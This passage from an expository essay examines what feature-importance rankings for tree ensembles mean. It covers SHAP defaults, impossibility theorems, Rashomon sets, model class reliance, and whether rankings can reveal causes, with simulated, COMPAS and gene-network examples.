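The variant an analyst gets depends on a software default that is easy to overlook. Since version 0.47, dated March 2025 in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), SHAP's default setting has been "auto". According to the documentation, this setting uses the interventional variant if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent variant if not. Filom and colleagues' description of the interventional variant as the default is therefore no longer quite right. Even before the change, *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) described that variant as the default only when users provided a reference dataset. Another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent variant by default. So if an analyst passes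 only a trained model to either package, the resulting ranking can depend on the order of the splits.

Shapley rankings also depend on the scale of the model's output. SHAP explains the log odds by default for an XGBoost classifier, but probabilities for a scikit-learn forest. A feature that pushes a prediction from 98 to 99.5 percent changes the log odds a lot but the probability very little. Two ensembles' rankings can therefore differ partly because they use different scales.

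### Confidence intervals and reporting in 2026

Recent studies treat the two versions as answers to separate questions and examine how accurately we can estimate each. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, provides confidence intervals for an observational importance score that divides the variance of the predictions among the features. In the running example, this score would again give 0.595 and 0.405. Gnasso reports that Whitehouse and colleagues developed intervals for the interventional version in the same year.

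In the main test, Gnasso simulated 500 cases and a function with coefficients of 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95 percent of the time did so in 91 to 96 percent of 100 runs, depending on the feature. This is encouraging, but the five features were independent, so the observational and interventional scores were the same. Estimating how real features depend on one another is harder, and the guarantee holds only if the analyst's estimate is accurate enough.

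A significance test also makes it more important to know which version the analyst used. With enough data, the observational score for X2 in the running example would be highly significant, even though the function ignores X2. A score of zero is easier to interpret. It means that knowing the feature doesn't change the average prediction, whatever else we know, so the predictions for real cases don't require it.

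In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) reviewed 105 works and concluded that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report feature attributions. For a tree ensemble, the most useful details to report would be the version of the Shapley value, the background data and the scale of the output, because readers can't tell what a SHAP ranking describes without them.

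### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even a correctly calculated Shapley value may not answer the question someone uses it to answer. Shapley values are complete, meaning that they add up to the prediction minus a baseline, and linear, meaning that the values for a sum of models equal the sum of each model's values. The main theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) shows that methods with these two properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, if the class of possible models is moderately rich.

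A small example shows how this can happen. Let a single feature take the values 1 to 5 equally often, and consider two models that a tree with five final groups could represent:

| X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Model B | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both models have an average output of 1 and return 2 when X is 3, so the Shapley value of X in that case is 1 for both. Raising X to 4 raises model A's output by 1 and lowers model B's by 1. Someone who knew only the Shapley value could not tell whether the output would rise or fall. The interventional and observational versions give the same value here because there are no other features to fill in.

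Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to tasks such as advising people how to change a decision and finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature. They recommend defining the task precisely and running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In the example, that means setting X to 4 and looking at the output. Their experiments used neural networks, but the advice works equally well for tree ensembles, which take little compute to run.

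Shapley values satisfy both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe the theorem as showing that the two are incompatible. Shapley rankings can also still be useful despite the theorem. In the example, the average size of the values is 1.2 for both models, which correctly shows that X moves their predictions equally far. It would be a mistake, though, to infer from a large positive value that increasing the feature would increase the prediction.

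A later paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. It proves that SHAP explanations are not informative about the space of decision trees. It also derives conditions under which explanations become informative, so the result depends on how much we already know about the model. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) argues that guarantees tend to hold only for models simple enough not to need explaining. That criticism is fair when explanations are offered without access to the model, but a developer who has the model can check a specific question directly.

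*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies to Bilodeau's group with a different kind of impossibility result. Its theorems show that a separate score for each feature cannot represent even the very simple functions they consider. With exclusive-or, for example, one cannot tell from two scores of 0.25 that neither input affects the expected output without the other. *Sum-of-Parts* therefore scores groups of features together. Huang and Marques-Silva raise a separate objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), where features that are logically irrelevant to a decision outrank relevant ones.

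Grouping also reduces the conflict between the interventional and observational versions. If we group correlated features so that the groups are independent of one another, each group's score is the same in both versions. In the running example, when X1 and X2 are both 1, the pair gets a value of 1 in both versions. But a score for the pair cannot show that the function uses only X1.

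## What does a ranking mean when equally accurate models disagree?

Apart from refit importance, all the scores discussed so far describe one trained model. Training could usually have produced many other models that predict about as well, and those models may rank the features differently. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose error is within a small margin of the best model's.

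His simplest example is linear regression. With 30 variables there are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1 percent of the lowest. He wrote out three equations to show what this might look like. Together they use 14 variables, and only one variable appears in more than one equation.

Breiman had seen the same thing with other models. When he removed a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights. He found 32 distinct solutions that had about equal test error but related the inputs to the output differently.

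Noise is one reason many different models can be about equally accurate, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025). When outcomes are noisy, complex models generalize poorly, so analysts turn to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those look about equally good. Redundant features can have the same effect even without noise.

### Reversing the ranking

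In the running example, the function that returns X1 has an error of 1.00 and permutation scores of 2 for X1 and 0 for X2. Suppose another analyst's model returns the average of X1 and X2. Its predictions differ from the ideal ones by half the difference between X1 and X2. This half-difference has a variance of 0.05, so the model's error is 1.05. Shuffling X1 raises the error to 1.60 and shuffling X2 raises it to 1.50, so the permutation scores are 0.55 for X1 and 0.45 for X2.

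If the correlation is 0.99 instead of 0.9, a model can ignore X1. A model that returns X2 then has an error of 1.02, and shuffling X2 raises the error to 3.

| Correlation | The model returns | Error | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | X1 | 1.00 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | the average of X1 and X2 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | X1 | 1.00 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | X2 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.98 |

The last two models have opposite rankings and nearly the same error. An analyst would need a test set of about 800 cases for the difference between 1.00 and 1.02 to reach two standard errors. Yet both rankings are correct, since each identifies the only feature its model uses.

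### One model, one procedure or all good models

A ranking can describe one fitted model or a learning procedure. To describe a procedure, we train repeatedly with new samples or random seeds and see how the scores vary. A ranking can also describe the whole Rashomon set, including accurate models that the procedure would never produce.

A ranking can be stable under repeated training even when models in the Rashomon set disagree about it. Suppose X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.99 and we fit an ordinary linear regression. With 100 training cases, X2 would rank above X1 in roughly a quarter of samples. With 10,000 cases this would almost never happen, because the regression would reliably identify X1 as the better predictor. The ranking would then be very stable, but a model that returned X2 as its prediction would still be only 2 percent less accurate.

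Programs can now list every good small decision tree, so a single tree can be compared with the whole set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares rankings from the best tree alone with rankings from the best 10,000 trees, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.71 on the "diabetes" dataset but −0.22 on "bank", where the best tree was a poor guide to the larger set. Rankings from the best 100 trees were much closer to those from the best 10,000, with tau of 0.89 on "diabetes" and 0.64 on "bank".

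The analyst's choices also affect which good model gets published. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) argues that in gene studies, the grid of settings analysts search can determine which genes they report. It recommends treating importance as a range instead of a single number.

### Model class reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, developed such a range. They measure a model's reliance on a feature by a ratio:

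reliance of f on feature j = (error of f after shuffling j) / (error of f)

A ratio of 1 means that shuffling the feature doesn't change the error, and a ratio of 2 means that the error doubles. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance of any model in the Rashomon set. If the upper end is low, no good model relies much on the feature, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower end is high, every good model relies on it.

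Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary program for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Because outsiders can't inspect the program, they trained models to reproduce its violent-recidivism scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They used a flexible class of regression models and counted a model as good if its error was at most about 10 percent higher than a reference model's.

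| Features shuffled together | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The two ranges don't overlap, so every good model in the class relies more on age, priors and charge than on race and sex. This result is much stronger than a ranking from the reference model alone. However, the bootstrap intervals, which allow for sampling error, overlap slightly.

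The conclusion applies to COMPAS itself only if at least one good model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured substitutes for them. The data cannot test this assumption. The limit of 3.61 was also the highest reliance possible for any model in the class, good or bad, so COMPAS may rely on age, priors and charge more than that.

The range depends heavily on which models the class includes. In the running example with a correlation of 0.99, the reliance on X1 is 3 for the function that returns X1 and 1 for the function that returns X2. But a linear model could also return 2 × X1 − X2. Its error is also 1.02, and shuffling X1 raises it to 8.98, a ratio of 8.8. Few people would choose this model, but it belongs to the Rashomon set of linear models if the margin is 0.02. Fisher and colleagues also define a version based on conditional permutation.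 For these three functions, the conditional ratio stays between 1 and 1.08 because X1 contains so little information that X2 lacks.

*CASHomon Sets* (2026) found that feature importance also depended on the model class in real data. Most good decision trees for the COMPAS data gave one feature based on priors an importance near zero or near one, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the set included several kinds of model, most of them gave that feature an importance between 0.25 and 0.6. The paper reports similar differences, to varying degrees, on every dataset it considered.

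### The Rashomon importance distribution

A range doesn't show whether most good models are near one end, and it can change a lot from sample to sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled an artificial dataset of 124 cases 500 times and found every good tree for each resample. The number of good trees varied from ten to over ten thousand. In one resample, the reliance on a feature called X2 ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 (measured as a difference, so 0 means no reliance), which suggests that good models don't need it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that they all need it.

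Their method combines the resamples:

1. Draw many bootstrap samples from the data.
2. Find the Rashomon set for each sample.
3. Calculate the feature's importance in every model in each set.
4. For each value k, find the share of models in each set whose importance is at most k, and average these shares over the samples.

The method produces a distribution of importance for each feature and works with almost any importance score. In simulations with known formulas, intervals from this distribution contained the true importance on new data 95 percent of the time, whereas each competing method missed it entirely for at least one feature. The intervals also overlapped more from one dataset to the next. For noisy data, the median overlap was 0.69, where 1 means identical intervals, compared with less than 0.55 for the older methods.

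Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes linked to high HIV activity in 14,614 infected cells from two donors. LINC00486, which no previous literature had connected to HIV, ranked first, with a 78.4 percent probability of positive importance. They describe this as strong evidence that the gene "is necessary for good models", but in 96.2 percent of the resamples, the range of model class reliance for the gene included zero, meaning that at least one good tree gained nothing from it. The gene is therefore not necessary for a good model, though many good trees use it, which is a reason to study it further.

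The connection to the true process also depends on the assumption that models close to it in error are also close to it in importance. Donnelly and colleagues show that this is realistic for some kinds of model, but it fails if X2 is an exact copy of X1, because a model can then have the same error as the true process while giving all the importance to the copy. The method also counts every good tree equally, so if a dataset contained ten near-copies of a gene, each would probably appear in fewer of the trees and look less important.

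Analysts can compute the full set of good models for only a few kinds of model, mainly small trees and linear models. For boosted ensembles and large forests, they usually have to settle for a sample. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends the approach to unmeasured variables.

### Does a forest already spread the credit?

A random forest might avoid the problem, since it averages hundreds of different trees. Breiman suggested that combining many competing models could make the result less arbitrary. He cited a study of toxic chemicals in which averaging many four-variable logistic regressions was more accurate and stable than using one.

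In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome depended only on X1. They trained a single tree and a forest, both with a maximum depth of two. Every model in the table below was perfectly accurate.

| Correlation of X1 and X2 | Tree: X1, X2 | Forest: X1, X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.84, 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.61, 0.39 |
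| 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.49, 0.51 |

When X2 was an exact copy of X1, the tree assigned all the importance to one of them, while the forest divided it almost equally, as we would want from an average over competing models. But the forest also gave X2 an importance of 0.16 when it was unrelated to both X1 and the outcome, even though accurate prediction doesn't require X2 in that case. This may be because some programs rescale each tree's scores to add up to 1, so a shallow tree that happened to split only on X2 would give it all the importance. In any case, the forest spreads importance across features partly because it chooses candidate features at random, not because it has found good alternatives.

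Each tree in a forest can be a fairly poor predictor, because only the average of the trees has to be good, so the trees are also not a sample from the Rashomon set. The finished forest is therefore one model, and other forests may be just as accurate.

In *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests*, Smith, Mansilla and Goulding show how much those other forests can differ. Their method starts with a trained forest and, where possible, replaces splits on other features with equivalent splits on the feature of interest. It then swaps whole trees for others in the forest that make the same predictions but rely on the feature more. This gives the upper end of the range of reliance on that feature, and doing the reverse gives the lower end.

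Smith and colleagues tested the method on an outcome that was the exclusive-or of features A and B, with a third feature, C, that was an exact copy of B. Shuffling A lowers the accuracy of every good forest by 50 percentage points. Shuffling B or C can lower it by anything from 0 to 50 points, depending on how much the forest uses the other copy instead. The method recovered these ranges. In breast cancer data, where the forest was 95.74 percent accurate, almost all the features had wide ranges, and for each feature they found a forest that performed as well without relying on it.

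The breast cancer result may overstate the disagreement. The swapped forests match the original on the data at hand, but the published NeurIPS reviews of *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests* (2020) question whether they would do as well on new cases. The swaps make the trees more alike, and a forest's accuracy depends on its trees being different. This concern doesn't affect the exclusive-or example, because replacing B with an exact copy doesn't change the prediction for any case.

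Forests can still be useful for finding relevant features. In simulations by Donnelly and colleagues, median scores from ordinary forests over 500 bootstrap samples separated relevant features from irrelevant ones as well as the new method did. Averaging across trees probably protects a ranking from the most arbitrary splits in a single tree, but how much depends on the forest's settings. It also doesn't show how much the ranking from another good forest could differ.

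### Testing whether two ranks differ

Even for one fixed model, the order of two features may be due to chance, because most scores come from a limited number of cases or random draws. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed a test for this. If the runner-up is the closest rival, the test comes down to

z = (top score − second score) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

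where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. At the 5 percent level, z must exceed 1.96. The threshold for a one-sided comparison planned in advance would be only 1.64, but here the analyst picks out the top feature after seeing the scores, and its lead may partly be luck. After verifying the top rank, the analyst tests the next one, and continues until a test fails.

Goldwasser and Hooker tried to verify feature rankings based on Shapley values for neural networks, which they estimated by random sampling. In a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, they could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the predictions they examined. An earlier method by Neuhof and Benjamini, which corrects for every possible comparison between features, tended to verify fewer ranks. TreeSHAP would avoid much of this sampling error for a tree ensemble, but permutation and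 refit scores would still depend on the test cases.

The test cannot detect disagreement between models. The model that returns the average of X1 and X2 gives them scores of 0.55 and 0.45. With one shuffle per feature, it would take roughly 1,200 test cases to establish that X1 ranks first. A million cases would settle the order for this model, but other good models would still rank the features differently.

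### When methods disagree about the same model

Different importance methods can also rank the features of one model differently. Ayad and colleagues compared six methods for explaining individual predictions, including three versions of SHAP, and found that the scores differed notably in size and even in sign. Some of these differences are errors. For example, most of the methods favored one input, X1, in the exclusive-or function, where both inputs matter equally.

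Other differences depend on how correct importance is defined. For the outcome that depended only on X1, Ayad and colleagues set the true importance of X2 equal to its correlation with X1. This standard is closer to marginal association than to functional dependence. At a correlation of 0.9, a method that gave X2 zero importance would be badly wrong, even though the function does not include X2. Averaging the rankings from several methods would not resolve such a disagreement, because the methods measure different things.

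### From the model to the data

People who read a ranking as information about the data usually reason that if an accurate model relies most on X1, X1 must be the most informative feature. When the correlation is 0.99, the same reasoning applied to the model that ranks X2 first implies that X2 is the most informative. Both models are accurate, so accuracy can't justify either conclusion. Each ranking is still true of its own model, and anyone auditing that model should use it.

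This also lets people choose the explanation they prefer. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a measure of this called explanation hackability. It takes the feature that appears most often in the top k of near-optimal models, and subtracts the share of models that include it from 1. The paper concludes that at a value of zero nobody can manipulate the explanation without losing accuracy. That seems too strong, since zero only requires all the models to have one top-k feature in common, and an analyst could still choose among models that differ on the rest.

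Models in the Rashomon set can disagree even when the data can distinguish between them, because the analyst chooses the margin. With a correlation of 0.99 and 10,000 test cases, the data would clearly favor the model that returns X1 over the one that returns X2. A margin of 2 percent would keep both, even though only X1 has a conditional association with the outcome. A wide margin makes sense when slightly worse models would be acceptable in practice, but for a claim about the population, the margin should reflect how well the data can separate the models.

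Refit importance is a partial check for any ensemble. The Rashomon set contains a model without the feature exactly when the feature's refit importance is no larger than the margin. In the running example with a correlation of 0.99, the refit importance of X1 is 0.0199, so a margin of 0.02 is barely large enough to include a model without X1. An analyst who wants to claim that a feature matters in the data, and not just in one forest, can start by retraining the forest without it.

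## Can a ranking show what causes the outcome?

Retraining can show that a feature is associated with the outcome in the data, but changing that feature might still do nothing to the outcome. Zhao and Hastie (2019) give an example in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. Suppose each extra hour of study raises a student's grade, and a teacher who sees only the grades trains a model to estimate how long each student studied. Entering a higher grade into the model raises the estimate, but giving the student a few extra points doesn't change how long they studied.

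We can ask what changes the model's output or what changes the outcome in the world. We can answer the first question by running the model on altered inputs. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2025) look for factors that make a difference to a predictor's behavior. The second question is about students, patients or genes, and running the model more often won't answer it.

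### Three causal stories with the same data

At least three causal stories fit the running example.

| Causal story | For instance | Raise X1 by 1 | Raise X2 by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2 causes X1, which causes Y | salt raises blood pressure, which damages the heart | Y rises by 1 | Y rises by 0.9 |
| X1 causes both X2 and Y | blood pressure affects a home reading and the heart | Y rises by 1 | no change |
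| Y causes X1, which causes X2 | an infection causes fever, which causes sweating | no change | no change |

All three stories can produce exactly the same data. In the infection story, this happens if Y has variance 2, X1 is half of Y plus noise with variance 0.5, and X2 is 0.9 × X1 plus noise with variance 0.19. X1 and X2 then have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and Y still equals X1 plus independent noise with variance 1.

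The data are the same in each story, so any ranking computed from them is the same too. X1 always has a permutation importance of 2, and X2 always has one of 0. Someone who read these scores as causal effects would wrongly conclude that salt has no effect in the first story and that cooling the patient would cure the infection in the last. A larger sample would not help tell the stories apart, because they all imply the same distribution of the data.

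Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal inference, argues in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that questions about policy require experimental data or assumptions about what experiments would show. In his view, a forest describes "the prediction process chosen by the analyst", not the process by which nature produced the data. This conflicts with Breiman's hope that we could learn about nature by studying an accurate forest.

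### Mediators, confounders and colliders

In the salt example, blood pressure is a mediator, meaning that salt affects the heart through it. When a model already has a patient's blood pressure as an input, adding salt intake doesn't improve its predictions, so salt gets an importance score of zero even though it is a real cause.

An unrecorded mediator can also mislead. Zhao and Hastie recount how Rich Caruana and colleagues trained models to predict deaths from pneumonia, and one predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. The prediction was accurate under that policy, but using it to justify sending people with asthma home would have been dangerous.

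A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome. In the home-reading example, the confounder is true blood pressure. If nobody had recorded it, the home reading would have the highest importance, even though adjusting the device would not help the heart. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a study of people taking GLP-1 drugs, warns that its most influential predictors may be markers of disease severity rather than determinants of how patients respond.

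A collider is a common effect of two variables. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), blood glucose is a collider because both diabetes and eating carbohydrates raise it. A model predicts diabetes from glucose and carbohydrates. Since a recent high-carbohydrate meal can explain high glucose without diabetes, eating carbohydrates lowers the model's prediction. A reader could wrongly conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

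Suppose diabetes severity Y and carbohydrates C are independent standard normal variables, and glucose is G = Y + C. The best prediction of Y from G and C is G − C, which has no error. Without C, the best prediction is G/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. C therefore has a refit importance of 0.5, even though it doesn't affect Y and, on its own, isn't associated with Y.

Adding features to a model may therefore make its ranking a worse guide to the causes. Recording glucose makes a feature that is not a cause look like one, although recording the true blood pressure would correct an error of this kind.

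### Vowels's simulations

Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, tested whether importance scores could be used to identify a known cause. He simulated 10,000 cases with eight features and trained a linear regression, a random forest with default settings, and a neural network. In one dataset, where the features were independent and had equal effects on the outcome, Y, every method scored them about equally.

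In a second dataset, the features affected one another:

X = C − 2A + noise

D = −2X + noise

K = A + noise

Y = 2K − D + noise

H = Y/2 + noise

The other two features, F and G, were effects of X and D. Raising X by 1 lowers D by 2, which raises Y by 2. X had a correlation of 0.92 with Y. Vowels then removed some features and retrained the models. The table lists the features that stood out each time, as measured by coefficients for the regression, Shapley values for the network, and both impurity importance and Shapley values for the forest.

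| Features removed | Linear regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | K, H, D | K, D, H | H |
| H | K, D | K, D | C, D |
| H and D | X, G, K | X, G, K | mainly G |
| H, D and G | X, K | X, K | no clear pattern |

With all the features available, H, which is an effect of the outcome, received nearly all the importance in the forest's ranking, and X received almost none. The low score for X makes sense as a measure of conditional association, because X adds no predictive information once K and D are included. H scored high because, according to the equations, it alone predicts Y about as accurately as K and D do together, and a tree can use it by splitting on a single feature.

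Vowels describes the forest's other results as unpredictable. The choice of C over K is indeed odd, since K affects Y directly and C affects it only through X and D. A likely reason is that K's links to Y oppose each other, while C's do not. K raises Y directly, but K is high when A is high, and a high A lowers Y through X and D. A tree must split finely on D before K's direct effect shows.

Vowels concludes that importance scores can't reliably reveal even correlations. X's near-zero score, despite its association with the outcome, supports this conclusion for low scores. He recommends measuring each feature's association with the outcome separately, or using causal discovery, which searches for causal graphs that fit the data. Measuring associations separately would have detected X's, but H would still have ranked first. A standard discovery method, the PC algorithm, recovered most of the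 graph, although it got one link wrong and left the direction of others open. It also assumes no unrecorded common causes, which was true here because Vowels had designed the data.

### When a causal reading is justified

Randomization is the most reliable basis for a causal reading. If an experimenter sets a feature at random, nothing else can cause both the feature and the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the feature then has a marginal association with the outcome exactly when it has a causal effect, at least for the values the experiment covers.

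This result applies to the importance of a feature on its own, not to every ranking. If researchers randomized people's salt intake and then measured their blood pressure, a model that used both as features could still give salt intake a score of zero.

Without randomization, a causal reading needs a causal graph. Zhao and Hastie start from the partial dependence plot, which shows a model's average output as one feature changes. To calculate a point on the plot, the program sets feature j to the value x for every case, leaves the other features alone and averages the predictions. Pearl's formula for a causal effect has the same form:

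E[Y | do(Xj = x)] = E[g(x, other features)]

Here do(Xj = x) means that someone sets Xj to x in the world, and g is the function that gives the average outcome for each combination of features. The formula is valid if the other features meet Pearl's back-door criterion, which has two parts:

1. None of them is an effect of Xj.
2. They block every back-door path, which is a path between Xj and the outcome that starts with an arrow into Xj. Such paths usually run through common causes.

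In the home-reading story, the plot for X2 is correctly flat. The plot is also flat in the salt story, but there it should rise by 0.9 for each unit of X2. It is wrong because X1 is an effect of X2, which breaks the first condition. In the infection story, the plot for X1 has a slope of 1, although the true effect is zero. Adjusting for other features can't correct this slope because Y causes X1.

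A causal reading is harder to justify for a whole ranking than for one plot. If we apply the criterion to each feature in turn, holding all the others fixed, its first condition requires that no feature affects any other. This is rarely plausible for medical records or gene activity.

Zhao and Hastie applied the method to air pollution in the Boston housing data. They assumed that pollution affects none of the other recorded features and that those features cover all the common causes. The plots from three kinds of tree ensemble suggested that pollution makes little difference to house prices until nitric oxides reach about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, where prices drop. They say the drop could be causal or could come from remaining confounding.

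In the same data, houses farther from Boston's employment centers tend to be worth more. But when Zhao and Hastie held the other features fixed, greater distance lowered the predicted price, mainly very close to the city. They think the overall pattern is probably indirect, for example because city districts have more crime, which lowers prices. A ranking would give distance a single unsigned score, which would not show that the two relationships have opposite signs.

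Pearl wrote that uninterpretable models do not allow a causal interpretation, which seems too strong given this work. But the causal interpretation comes from the graph, and the forest only estimates the averages. Pearl accepts these separate roles. Zhao and Hastie say that their plots should not replace a randomized experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Causal Shapley values and causal forests

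Causal Shapley values use the causal graph to compute each feature's score. Unlike interventional Shapley values, they fill in the missing features with the values those features would take if someone set the known features in the world. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) makes a similar distinction for plots. Its total dependence plot lets the other features respond when one feature changes, whereas a partial dependence plot shows only the direct effect on the model's output.

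For a case where X1 and X2 are both 1, the causal Shapley values in the running example are:

| Causal story | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| X2 causes X1, which causes Y | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| X1 causes both X2 and Y | 1 | 0 |
| Y causes X1, which causes X2 | 1 | 0 |

With causal Shapley values, salt now gets some credit, which is an improvement. But in the infection example, X1 still gets all the credit, although changing it would not affect Y. This is because causal Shapley values measure how changes in the world would affect the prediction, not the outcome.

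*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) works through a similar case, where X causes M, M causes Y, and a model predicts M from X and Y. When both features are 1, observational Shapley values give about 0.31 to X and 0.19 to Y. Causal Shapley values give 0.375 to X and 0.125 to Y, so Y still gets a quarter of the total attribution even though it is an effect of M.

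Causal Shapley values can rank some features well on simulated data with known effects. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) compared several methods' rankings with the true effects. For features that no other feature causes, the paper's own method was nearly perfect, causal Shapley values came close to it, and observational Shapley values did considerably worse.

Analysts with real data rarely know the causal graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates it with the PC algorithm and uses it to explain a random forest. In a simulation of cardiovascular risk, its scores were closer to the true effects of diet and sleep than the other methods' scores were. But the comparison left out body mass index, a mediator affected by diet and sleep, because its true value was hard to interpret. Causal methods would be most useful for mediators, so this is weak evidence. Other tests in the paper measured how well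 the model predicted as features were added in order of importance, which doesn't show whether the features are causes.

A causal forest estimates effects on the outcome itself. The analyst chooses one feature as the treatment, such as taking a drug, and the algorithm builds trees to separate groups of people in whom the treatment has different effects. The estimates are valid only if the recorded features account for all confounding and there are similar people both with and without the treatment. *Decoding the genomic symphony*, a review of research on brain disorders, describes the preparation such methods need, including defining the causal quantity of interest and checking the assumptions. A causal forest can also rank features, but it ranks them by how much the treatment's effect varies with them. Age might come first because a drug works better in younger people, even if age has no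 other effect on the outcome.

### Tests against known causes

Biologists use importance rankings to look for genes that regulate other genes, and they can test the results directly against simulated networks or experiments that switch genes off. GENIE3 trains a random forest to predict each gene's activity from that of all the others, and researchers treat a high importance score as evidence of regulation. GRNBoost does the same with boosted trees.

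Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?*, simulated networks of 25 genes in 800 cells. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 means that every true link ranks above every false one. The table shows each method's score on clean data and how much it fell in two harder settings.

| Method | Clean data | 80% of values lost as zeros | 16 hidden confounders |
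|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest importance | 0.895 | −0.67 | −0.25 |
| Simple correlation | 0.811 | −0.28 | −0.21 |
| NOTEARS, a causal method | 0.992 | −0.46 | −0.34 |

On clean data the forest found links better than correlation did, though not as well as NOTEARS, whose assumptions matched the simulation. Missing values hurt the forest most, probably because its splits can no longer separate signal from noise. Hidden confounders lowered the scores of all six methods in the study to between 0.59 and 0.70.

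These scores ignore the direction of each link, which is where rankings are weakest. Sprengel and Velten (2026) counted direction in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*. In simulated networks of 10 genes, a boosted version called GRNBoost2 scored 0.53 on a combined measure of precision and recall, the lowest of five methods, while the best scored 0.92. GRNBoost2 often reversed cause and effect. A simple comparison of average gene activity with and without each gene switched off scored 0.80, but it used the experimental labels, which GRNBoost2 ignores.

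Causal methods have done less well on data from real cells. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) tested methods on two experiments, covering more than 300,000 cells in total, in which biologists had suppressed hundreds of genes one at a time. Methods designed to find causes did no better than methods with no basis in causal theory, and those that used the experimental data did no better than those that didn't. These results show how hard it is to find causes, but they don't mean that importance scores identify them.

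Sprengel and Velten also used a screen of melanoma cells. On 40 genes chosen for data quality, the simple comparison usually did best and GRNBoost2 came second or third. GRNBoost2 placed some genes upstream of STAT1, although the accepted view is that STAT1 regulates them. Nobody knows the true network in these cells, so the tests relied partly on which genes changed when another was switched off. That probably favored the simple comparison, which measures the same kind of change.

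### Rankings as a screen for experiments

Defenders of importance rankings can argue that a ranking could help researchers choose which experiments to run first, even if it doesn't prove causation. This defense is reasonable if the top of the list contains more causes than a random selection of features would.

The evidence that a ranking can show causes is mixed. In the clean simulation, the forest put most of the true links near the top. In the melanoma data, Sprengel and Velten also checked how often linked genes belonged to the same known gene set. The methods scored between 0.13 and 0.27, with GRNBoost2 second. Random guessing would have scored 0.13, so the best method did about twice as well as chance, and sharing a gene set is weaker evidence than a causal effect. In the tests based on switching genes off, many methods did little better than chance on randomly chosen genes.

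Medical studies sometimes use rankings in this limited way. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* ranks predictors of cognitive decline, including walking speed. It cautions that a high score for walking speed doesn't mean that making people walk faster would change their risk. It also matches modifiable features to existing treatment guidelines, but any evidence that those treatments work has to come from the research behind the guidelines.

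Refit importance is a poor choice for a screen when the data include mediators, because it can discard the causes that act through them. Scoring each feature alone would keep those causes but produce more false leads. Methods that spread credit among correlated features may also help, as they did in the simulated drug response with 40 causal genes. Researchers can also remove features measured after the outcome, since these can't have caused it. A laboratory that skipped this step with Vowels's data and tested only the forest's top feature would have experimented on H, found no effect, and never tested X.

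## What does a ranking leave out of how an ensemble decides?

An importance ranking reduces a tree ensemble to one number per feature, leaving out the splits, thresholds and votes that produce each decision. Anyone who has the model can read all of these directly and follow a case from the top of each tree to its final group.

Suppose a lender uses three trees and approves a loan if at least two of them vote for it:

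- Tree A votes yes if income is over 50.
- Tree B votes yes if debt is under 10.
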